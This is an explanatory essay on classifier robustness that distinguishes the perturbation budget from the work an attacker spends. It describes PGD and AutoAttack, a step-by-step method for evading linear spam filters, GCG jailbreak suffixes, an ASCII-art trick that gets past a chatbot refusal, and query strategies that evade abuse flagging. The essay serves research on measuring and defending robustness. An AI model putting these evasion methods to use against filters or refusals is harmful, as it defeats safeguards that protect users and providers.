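# Perturbation Budget and Attacker Work: Two Separate Measures of Classifier Robustness

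## Background: adversarial examples, robust accuracy and how attacks are run

The adversarial robustness of a classifier is the degree to which it keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually report it as a percentage at a given limit on the alteration, such as "60% robust at epsilon = 8/255". In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured 59.53% at that limit for an image classifier that Carmon and colleagues had published a year earlier with a figure of 62.5%. Understanding these figures requires knowing what an attacker may change, what the percentage counts and how an attack works.

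### Inputs, distances and the epsilon-ball

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog", "ship" and "truck". Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score.

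An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Without limits, the attacker could replace a photograph of a frog with one of a ship, and "ship" would then be the right answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the assumption behind the usual limits, that a small enough change leaves the input's true class the same. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common.

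The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to between 0 and 1, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every value move by up to eight levels. An attacker may change a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 to any colour with red between 112 and 128, green between 56 and 72, and blue between 192 and 208. The attacker may also change every other pixel by up to eight levels per value at the same time. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls this budget the most common case for CIFAR.

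The l2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An l2 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. With a budget of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the attacker can change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that budget.

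The epsilon-ball of an input is the set of all inputs within epsilon of it, measured by the distance specified in the claim. Under l-infinity, the ball is a 3,072-dimensional box centred on the original photograph.

### Exact and measured robust accuracy

Exact robust accuracy is the share of test inputs whose epsilon-ball contains no misclassified point, whether or not anyone could find such a point. For a classifier *f*, a distance *d* and *n* test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with correct labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

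$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x')=y_i\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it fails. One bad point anywhere in the ball is enough for a 0. The unaltered input lies in its own ball, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure too, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy (89.69% for the Carmon network). Nothing in the formula stands for the effort of finding the bad point.

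Nobody can compute this number by checking every point in the ball. Even if the attacker keeps to whole levels, each value has up to 17 permitted settings at 8/255, which gives as many as 17^3,072 different images around a single photograph, a number with about 3,780 digits. More efficient methods exist, but they do not scale to large networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), which introduced a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, notes that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. This means that no known algorithm can handle every case without its running time becoming impractical as the problem grows.

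Researchers therefore run attacks, which search a small part of the ball for a point that the classifier gets wrong. Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the particular attacks used. Any adversarial example an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss some that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on exact robust accuracy.

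Accuracy measured under a weak attack can exceed the exact robust accuracy by several points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand changes of up to eight levels, then attacked it with full access at that same budget. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The network and the budget were the same in all three runs, so the exact robust accuracy on those test images was also the same. The runs show only that it is at most 45.8%.

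Current papers still use "robust accuracy" for both the exact figure and the measured one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines it as the fraction of test images for which no successful perturbation exists, which is the exact figure. The paper adds that attack results give only an upper bound, because stronger attacks may yet be discovered. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines it as the percentage of samples that the model classifies correctly "under adversarial attacks", which is the measured figure. If a paper reports a percentage without a proof, that percentage is the measured figure.

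### A gradient attack, step by step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss function, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, while PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it.

1. **Start.** The attacker takes the original image and picks a random point in its epsilon-ball. Some versions begin at the original image itself.
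2. **Gradient step.** The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. In the l-infinity version every value then moves by the same fixed amount, the step size, in its own direction.
3. **Projection.** Some values may now lie further than epsilon from where they were in the original image. The attacker resets each of these to the nearest permitted value, which puts the image back in the ball.
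4. **Repeat.** The attacker goes back to the gradient step from the new point, and stops when the classifier errs or the planned number of steps runs out.

In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, slightly simplified, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

where *L* is the loss, *α* the step size, sgn the sign of each entry (plus or minus) and Π the projection. Suppose the red value of some pixel was 120 in the original, the random start put it at 125, and the gradient keeps pointing upward. With a step of two levels it goes to 127, then to 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. There it stays until the gradient changes sign.

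Each step requires one forward pass, which runs the image through the network's layers to get the scores, and one backward pass, which works back through the same layers to get the gradient. A hundred steps on one image therefore take a hundred passes of each kind, and each new random start takes another hundred of each. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses typical settings, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 100 steps.

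Whether 100 steps are enough depends on the network. The loss has many local peaks inside the ball, and the search can settle on one that does not fool the classifier. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker with full access usually needs 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they also cite cases that took a million. Their test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often.

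Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, so that whoever proposes a defence does not make such choices. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. The gradient-based attacks are allowed 100 steps per run, and Square Attack is allowed 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On the Carmon network, the individual attacks left accuracies of 61.74%, 59.54%, 60.12% and 66.63%, and together they left the 59.53% quoted at the start. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark, and credits its fixed settings, its automatic convergence checks and the diversity of its attacks.

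### Access, adaptive attacks and certificates

Access means what the attacker can see or query. With white-box access, the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can run the backward pass that PGD needs. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of an online service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also includes gray-box cases between these two, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Most robustness figures come from white-box attacks. These test the classifier against the worst case because they give the attacker full access, and a model that truly withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less.

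A black-box attacker has to use queries in place of the gradient. If the service returns scores, the attacker can try small changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class, as Square Attack does. If the service returns only the label, the attacker can start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it toward the original, rejecting every move that would restore the correct label. Both methods are slower than PGD, since one backward pass gives a direction for all 3,072 values, while one query tests only one change. Estimates of how many queries are needed differ. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that attacks needing over 100,000 queries were not unusual, while Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. A black-box attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training a substitute model, creating adversarial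 examples with full access to it, and submitting them to the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues argue that surviving well-known attacks at their default settings is weak evidence of robustness, because those attacks were tuned against older defences. A new defence may make gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Croce and colleagues describe a network by Xiao and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack had cut to 18.50%. They noticed that Square Attack did better on it than the gradient-based attacks, which should not happen if the gradients are informative. They then restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and the figure fell to 7.40%.

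A certificate is a proof that the epsilon-ball around a given input contains no misclassified point, so no attack that stays inside the ball can succeed, however much work goes into it. Formal verification translates the network into mathematical constraints and uses a solver to prove that no point in the ball violates them. The computation required grows so fast with network size that this is mostly impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that returns the label the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input. One can then prove that the new classifier's label stays the same within some l2 radius of the input.

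The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate is a lower bound on exact robust accuracy, and the measured figure is an upper bound. The two are occasionally close. Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% for a handwritten-digit classifier by Zhang and colleagues at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the exact figure lies between the two. More often the lower bound is far too low, especially for networks trained without regard to certification, because an input without a certificate may still have no adversarial example near it. Certificates also cover only the inputs for which the proof was carried out. Carlini and colleagues stress this limit because users care about inputs that nobody has seen yet.

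### The same terms for language models

A chatbot has no single correct label for each prompt, so an attack on one usually aims for a jailbreak instead of a misclassification. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs or requests on which an attack succeeds within its limits. The same rate can be computed for image classifiers. AutoAttack, for example, succeeded on about a third of the images that the Carmon network had classified correctly. White-box access, black-box access and adaptive attacks mean the same as before, but the epsilon-ball is hard to apply to text. There is nothing halfway between two words, and the number of altered characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of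 a chatbot that refuses a prompt containing a forbidden term but answers when the term is drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters. They put the semantic distance between the two prompts at exactly zero, although the prompts have almost no characters in common. Someone testing for jailbreaks will often allow any prompt and limit the number of attempts instead.

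## The perturbation budget as a rule about permitted inputs

For a given photograph, the perturbation budget determines which other images count as legitimate attacks. If an attacker fools a classifier with an image in which one colour value has moved by nine levels, that image is no evidence against a claim made at 8/255, because it lies outside the epsilon-ball. Carlini and colleagues hold published attacks to the same standard. If a defence is claimed to withstand l2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to stay within 1.5 to refute the claim. A successful attack under some other limit may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

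### Why the budget is small

Epsilon is usually kept small so that the true label does not change, and this is partly for the sake of scoring. People have labelled the test photographs but not the images around each one. If small changes never alter what a photograph shows, its label applies to the whole ball, and a program can count the errors without more human labelling. This method fails when the ball is too large. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, so that grey image would have to be labelled both "frog" and "ship".

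Real attackers are not bound by a perturbation budget. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original it must resemble. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual distance measures.

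Gilmer and colleagues tried a different rule on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network was meant to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and as of July 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit, although experts had tried. Gilmer and colleagues drew a straight line at a random angle across each digit, which left the digit readable. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, and they used neither the network's weights nor its training data.

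Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-based limits do not match real threats well, but defend them because a precise limit makes a claim testable and because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. The experiment with the lines shows that the converse does not hold, since a classifier that withstands small changes may still fail against those attackers. The two papers share an author, Ian Goodfellow, and differ less on the facts than on how useful the small-epsilon problem is as an exercise. Their dispute is over which inputs an attacker should be allowed to use, which is a separate question from how much work an attack takes.

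### A permission, not a price

Under the perturbation budget, an image at the edge of the epsilon ball is as acceptable as one next to the original. An attacker therefore incurs no penalty for using more of epsilon, although the word "budget" suggests spending. An image outside the ball is unacceptable no matter how much effort went into it. The rule is equivalent to a penalty of zero for every input in the ball and infinity for every other input.

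The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single gradient step whose size is the full epsilon, so it needs exactly as much computation at a budget of 0.5 as at 0.1. Evans (2019), in the lecture *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, showed this attack at budgets from 0.1 to 0.5 along a scale labelled "Adversary Power". Earlier in the lecture, he had divided an attacker's capabilities into information, actions and resources, and described resources as how much the attacker can spend. Epsilon belongs under actions in that division.

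Raising epsilon cannot increase the least work an attacker needs to succeed. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so an attacker who can succeed at 4/255 can submit the same image at 8/255. But we cannot infer from epsilon how much work success takes at a given budget, or how quickly that work falls as the budget grows.

### The parallel with cryptography

Encryption uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. A claim that an encryption method is secure starts from an attack model, which lists what the attacker may do. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker can only intercept encrypted messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker may also choose messages and have them encrypted, and in a chosen-ciphertext attack they may choose ciphertexts and have them decrypted.

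Key length is independent of what the attacker may request, such as encryptions of chosen plaintexts. It determines how much work it takes to try every key, which is up to 2^56 attempts for a 56-bit key and up to 2^128 for a 128-bit key.

Epsilon corresponds to the attack model in cryptography. Allowing changes of up to eight levels per value is like allowing an attacker to choose plaintexts. Most claims about classifiers include nothing that corresponds to key length. The parallel is loose in one respect, since an attack model restricts what the attacker does during the attack, while epsilon restricts only the input submitted at the end. The label-only attack described earlier may query many images far outside the ball before it reaches one inside.

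Cryptographers use the letter epsilon for something else, which can cause confusion. A typical claim in cryptography is that no attacker who runs for at most *t* steps and makes at most *q* queries gains an advantage greater than epsilon. The advantage is how much better the attacker does than someone guessing, for example at telling which of two messages a ciphertext contains. Epsilon therefore measures the attacker's success, while *t* and *q* measure the work. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the Carmon network gets about 40% of its test images wrong under AutoAttack, but a cryptographer who reads "robust at epsilon = 8/255" might conclude that attacks succeed about 3% of the time. A smaller epsilon also makes a cryptographic claim stronger but a claim about a classifier weaker. From here on, epsilon means only the perturbation budget.

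### The cost of making a change and the cost of finding it

In this field, "cost" can mean either what an attacker loses by making a change or the work of finding that change, and both meanings come up in the same discussions. In the first sense, a spammer who deletes the product's name to get past a filter ends up with a message that sells less, and a fraudster who gives up certain purchases to avoid detection makes less money. The second sense covers the spammer's work to find out which words trigger the filter, which may involve sending thousands of trial messages.

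The attacker's loss from making a change depends only on the original input and the altered one, so anyone who has both can work it out. The effort of finding the change depends on how the search went. A spammer who gets the finished message from a friend still loses the product's name but skips the search. Here, attacker work means the effort of the search.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, kept the two apart, years before the current research on image classifiers began. In their setting a filter either blocks a message or lets it through. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can submit any other message to see what happens to it. The attacker also has a cost function that assigns a number to every possible message. The main form that Lowd and Meek study is

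$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i-x_i^{a}\rvert$$

where *x*ᵃ is the message the attacker would most like to send, *x* is the one actually sent, and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. In the simplest version each feature records whether a certain word is present and every *aᵢ* equals 1, so the cost is the number of words added or removed.

The attacker wants the message with the lowest cost that gets through the filter, or one whose cost is within some factor *k* of the lowest. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable by the attacker if finding such a message takes a polynomial number of queries, which means that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They define the query limit and the cost function independently.

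One of their examples shows how much perturbation size and attacker work can differ. Suppose a filter accepts only two messages. The attacker already knows the one further from their ideal message and wants the closer one, but every other query returns "blocked", which gives no hint of where to look. If there are 100 possible words and the closer message differs from the ideal in 20 of them, about 5 × 10^20 messages fit that description, and the attacker can do little except try them. The closer message is practically impossible to find, even though it requires only 20 word changes.

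Most spam filters are much easier to get past. Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. **Find a feature that matters.** Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's answer flips. The last feature changed must carry some weight.
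2. **Get close to the threshold.** Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message only just gets through.
3. **Compare the other features.** From there, change each of the others in turn and record how far it has to move before the answer flips. This gives its approximate weight.
4. **Use the best bargain.** Take the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change it in the ideal message until the message gets through.

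The result comes arbitrarily close to the minimum cost with a polynomial number of queries. For filters that only check whether words are present, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-hard, but the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter. Starting from the accepted message, the attacker repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the message still gets through. When no such step is left, the message's cost is at most twice the minimum, provided all word changes have equal cost.

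Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
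| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 |

Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker who switched from the full dictionary to 1,000 random words had to change about a third more words but needed only about an eleventh as many queries. Word changes and queries can also rise together, as the naive Bayes filter required more of both than the maximum entropy filter did. These figures are medians that leave out the runs in which the attack never found a word that mattered, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. The query counts are also specific to this algorithm, and Lowd and Meek say that an attacker who knows the domain could use far fewer.

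Later work kept the separation. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the polynomial result to filters for which either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Around the same time, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues called the number of queries "a second type of cost" in *Classifier Evasion*. They pointed out that making many queries uses up resources and attracts suspicion, which attackers try to avoid by opening several webmail accounts.

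Today's robustness claims replace Lowd and Meek's cost function with a distance, capped at epsilon, but include nothing equivalent to their limit on queries.

### Budgets in money

Distance works badly for tabular data, the rows of different kinds of facts that banks and insurers feed to their classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that it makes little sense to ask whether changing "Android phone" to "iPhone" in a payment record is imperceptible. They replace distance with the attacker's expenses. Each change has a price, and the attacker may use any altered record whose total price stays within a dollar budget. They note that early research used such costs and that the field largely abandoned them for norms once adversarial images appeared.

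One of their datasets holds about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. They price a change of device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20, roughly what a card cost on US darknet markets. A budget of $1 permits the same changes as a budget of $10, because nothing on the list costs an amount in between. A budget of $20 also permits changing the card type. Even when it is set in dollars, then, the budget is a rule about which inputs are permitted. Averaged over three types of classifier, their attack succeeded on 45.3% of records with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with a budget of $30.

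The dollar budget does not include the computing needed to search for an attack. The attack tries changing one feature at a time and keeps the change that moves the classifier's score most per dollar. This requires thousands of queries to the model, which can take seconds for one record. Kireev and colleagues also ran versions that kept the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one. Running time rose in proportion to the number kept, but success rates at a fixed dollar budget stayed within a percentage point of each other.

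More searching can find an alteration that costs less. The quick attack's alterations cost 1.8 times as much on average as those found by an exhaustive method, which always finds the lowest cost. For the median record, the quick attack matched that minimum, but for a few records its alteration cost over 100 times as much.

Kireev and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that costs capture the attacker's effort, "e.g., financial or computational". Their cost function takes only the original record and the altered one, so it can't account for computing time. Their profit figures also leave out computing time, since they subtract only the price of the alterations from the value of the transaction. This hardly matters when the search takes seconds on the attacker's own computer, but it would matter if every query risked getting an account blocked.

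### Expensive to carry out, easy to compute

Suppose a face-recognition camera guards a building, and an intruder has a copy of its model. In less than a second, she can use one gradient computation to find a false nose and chin that would make the model classify her as an employee. A workshop charges $5,000 to make the disguise, but that price does not show that the attack requires a lot of work or that the classifier is robust.

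By the test from the spam example, the $5,000 belongs to the rule about permitted inputs, because it follows from the two faces, the real one and the disguised one. The disguise counts against the classifier if the rule allows alterations costing up to $10,000, but not if the limit is $1,000. Computing one gradient is enough to find it in either case. A budget of 8/255 would exclude the disguise whatever it cost, because the disguise changes many pixels by far more than eight levels.

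The perturbation budget and attacker work are harder to separate when the attacker has to search with real objects. Nelson and colleagues warn that some combinations of features correspond to no real email or network packet, so an attacker cannot always submit the query that the theory calls for. Each trial may also cost money. Suppose a fraudster has no access to the model and has to test it with actual payments. He buys ten cards at $20 each, and only the tenth gets a payment through. The successful record differs from the original by one card, so the alteration costs $20. The $180 he spent on the other nine cards went to the search and counts as attacker work. A $30 limit on the alteration would permit this attack, but a $30 limit on total spending would have stopped him after the first card.

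## Attacker work and the units it is counted in

Attacker work is the amount of some resource that an attack spends to succeed. A figure for it means little without four other facts: how often the attack has to succeed, the perturbation budget, the attacker's access, and which inputs the attacker is trying to alter. "10,000 queries" might be the price of fooling a classifier on one photograph at 8/255, or on ninety photographs out of a hundred at 4/255. With those facts fixed, the definition is

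$$W(p)=\min_{A}\ \{\text{total resources that attack } A \text{ spends to succeed on a share } p \text{ of the targets}\}$$

where *A* ranges over every attack that keeps to the budget and the access. Nobody can list every attack, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on *W*. If an attack succeeds after 10,000 queries, success costs at most 10,000 queries, and a better attack may need 50. If an attack gives up after 10,000 queries, we learn only that this particular attack needs more.

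### Where the idea of a work factor comes from

Security engineers call this quantity the work factor. In 1949, Claude Shannon defined an early version as the average work needed to recover a cipher's key from a message of a given length, measured for instance in hours of human labour. He treated this separately from whether the message determines the key at all. Once a message is long enough, only one key turns it into readable text, and an attacker with enough time can always find that key by trying them all. Ciphers still differ enormously in how much labour the search takes.

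The least work needed for an attack can also be far less than the obvious method takes. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, and a machine testing a million keys per second would need over six trillion years on average to find the right one. People can solve these ciphers with a pencil because they start by counting which letters are common. If every test ruled out half of the remaining keys, 89 tests would be enough.

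According to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight principles in their 1975 tutorial on computer security, then added the work factor as one of two ideas from physical security that applied imperfectly to computers. One can calculate how many guesses it would take to find a key, but attackers in the 1970s often got in through a flaw in the system, and finding a flaw did not seem to involve systematic guessing. Smith reports that most practitioners now accept the principle, but he warns that figures for different kinds of attack often can't be compared. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but the trials are of different kinds.

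### Counting operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea of a work factor to jailbreaks and count it in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. They use this unit because it does not depend on the hardware and puts very different attacks on one scale. The total includes gradient computations, calls to a second model that rewrites prompts, and calls to a judge (a model that decides whether an answer is harmful).

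The usual estimate for a language model's forward pass is two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A forward pass through a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens therefore takes about 2*NL* operations, and a backward pass takes about twice that.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box jailbreak attack that adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and improves the suffix step by step. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, each step uses a backward pass to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them with forward passes, and keeps the best one. The target model then writes an answer and the judge reads it. As a worked example, suppose the target has 7 billion parameters, the request and suffix together have 100 tokens, the answer has 250 tokens, and a judge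 with 8 billion parameters reads 2,000 tokens. These lengths are typical of their experiments.

| Part of one GCG step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 | 4.2 trillion |
| Trying 128 replacements | 128 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 | 179.2 trillion |
| Writing the answer | 2 × 7 billion × 250 | 3.5 trillion |
| Judging the answer | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32.0 trillion |
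| Total | | 218.9 trillion |

A backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, and Ehghaghi and colleagues add half of that again for overhead, which gives the 3 in the first row. Ten steps take about 2.2 × 10^15 operations, and the gradient accounts for only 2% of them.

An attack that puts the request into a ready-made template needs only the operations in the last two rows, 35.5 trillion in total. Under a limit on the number of steps, a step of either attack counts the same, although a GCG step takes about six times as many operations. Without the judge, the ratio rises to 53. An attacker who reads the answers himself doesn't need a judge, but a count of operations doesn't include the time he spends reading.

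Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that operation counts may not reflect limits on memory speed, delays or how much of an attack can run in parallel. The formula is also only an estimate, and it overcounts when software stores its results for the unchanged start of a prompt. Convolutional image classifiers, such as many of those tested on CIFAR-10, reuse the same weights at many positions in the image, so their operations have to be counted layer by layer.

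### Steps, hours and money

Gradient steps are easy to count, and most papers on image attacks report them, but the amount of computation per step varies. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran GCG with 512 candidate replacements per step instead of 128. By the accounting in the table, each step then takes about three and a half times as much computation.

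The computation per step also differs between attacks on image classifiers. PGD needs the gradient of one number, the loss. Some other attacks, such as DeepFool, need the full Jacobian, which records how every input value affects the score of every class. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that the computation required for the Jacobian grows with the number of input values times the number of classes, and that researchers have largely overlooked this. If each class needs its own backward pass, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a step on a ten-class problem takes the equivalent of 21 forward passes, compared with three for a PGD step. With 1,000 classes, it takes more than 600 times as much computation as a PGD step.

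Wall-clock time matters when an opportunity is short, as with the illegal broadcast of a boxing match. It depends on equipment as much as on the attack, and Ehghaghi and colleagues say that the choice of processor and software can change it by orders of magnitude. Boreiko and colleagues removed the default one-minute limit from the BEAST attack to make their comparison fair, because a faster machine can do more searching in a minute. Extra machines shorten some attacks more than others. The 128 candidates in a GCG step can run in parallel, but the next step can't begin until they have finished.

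Money is the closest of these units to what an attacker cares about, and it lets us add computing, accounts and wages together. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on 200 requests, with up to ten steps each, which took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the size of the model. If renting the processor cost $1 an hour, the longest run would cost $10, or five cents per request. Dollar figures go out of date as prices fall.

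Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that operations can be converted to time or money by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract, so ranking attacks by operations also ranks them by cost. This holds only if the factor is the same for every attack. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays the provider's price per token for the target's computation, but pays for his own processor when he runs a second model to rewrite prompts. An attack that uses fewer operations could therefore cost more if most of them happen on the provider's side.

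Expert hours measure the work done before an attack is run, such as reading about a defence, finding its weakness and writing a loss function that exploits it. Shannon measured work this way. Adaptive attacks can require a lot of this work, which the counts of steps, queries and operations described so far leave out. Expert hours are also hard to compare, because the time taken to find the same weakness may range from an afternoon to more than a month, depending on the researcher.

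### Queries that raise alarms

Queries are the natural unit of work for a black-box attacker, because each one takes time, may cost money and leaves a record with the provider. Counting them all equally is reasonable if the target is a photo-labelling service that doesn't penalize users for any label it returns. It makes less sense for a filter that catches harmful images or malware, because the provider may slow down or suspend the account each time the filter catches something.

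*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) found that existing label-only attacks submit many queries that the filter would flag. These attacks move an accepted image towards the harmful original, and the filter flags every query that goes too far. The researchers designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. Some need only moderately more queries in total, but others need many more.

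Which attack takes less work depends on how much a flagged query counts relative to an unflagged one. Suppose one attack makes 1,000 queries, of which 500 are flagged, and another makes 4,000, of which 100 are flagged. If every query counts the same, the first attack takes a quarter of the work. If a flagged query counts as more than 8.5 unflagged ones, the second attack takes less work. If the provider suspends an account after 50 flags, the first attack uses up ten accounts and the second two.

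*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises this to any ratio between the weights given to flagged and accepted queries, with attacks that minimise the weighted total instead of either count. A search that keeps halving the distance between an accepted image and a flagged one is efficient when both answers have the same weight. When a flagged query counts for more, it is better to test points closer to the accepted image, which takes more queries but gets fewer of them flagged. Counting only queries can therefore make an attacker who avoids being flagged look inefficient.

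### Discovery, first use and reuse

A single figure for attacker work can combine three kinds of work. Discovery is inventing the method. First use is getting it to succeed on one input, which may include training a substitute model or optimising a suffix. Reuse is applying it to each further input. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about the work factor apply mainly to discovery, since a software flaw may take months to find and seconds to exploit.

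Suppose a team spends 400 hours, at $100 an hour, inventing a jailbreak that then costs five cents in computing per request. The first success costs $40,000.05. Over a million requests, the average cost falls to nine cents. If the team publishes its code, everyone else pays only five cents per request. All three figures are correct, but a claim that the model "costs $40,000 to break" would mislead anyone worried about the millionth request or about a stranger who downloads the code.

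Most published figures count only the work of running an attack. AutoAttack's limits on steps and queries, for example, exclude the research that went into its four attacks. This is sensible for an attack that anyone can download, but it understates how much work the first attacker had to do.

Precomputation moves work to a stage before the attack, where it may not be counted. Boreiko and colleagues, who compare jailbreaks by their total operations, give the extreme case of an attacker who has a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks. By their measure, copying an entry takes zero operations. They add that two of the attacks they tested, PRS and AutoDAN, start from prompts or suffixes prepared in advance, which hides part of the work. PRS, which makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help, had the highest success rates in their comparison, so the omission affects their most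 important result.

Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made prompts have limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. This is a fair point about a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks, but it is weaker for the models they tested. Anyone can download those models' weights, and a patch to the next version does not change the copies people already have. Even with a hosted chatbot, everyone who has the table can use it with almost no work until the developer patches the model.

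In the GCG example, finding a suffix in ten steps took about 2.2 × 10^15 operations. If the same suffix also works on another request, reusing it only requires the target model to generate one more answer, which takes 3.5 × 10^12 operations, about 1/600 as many.

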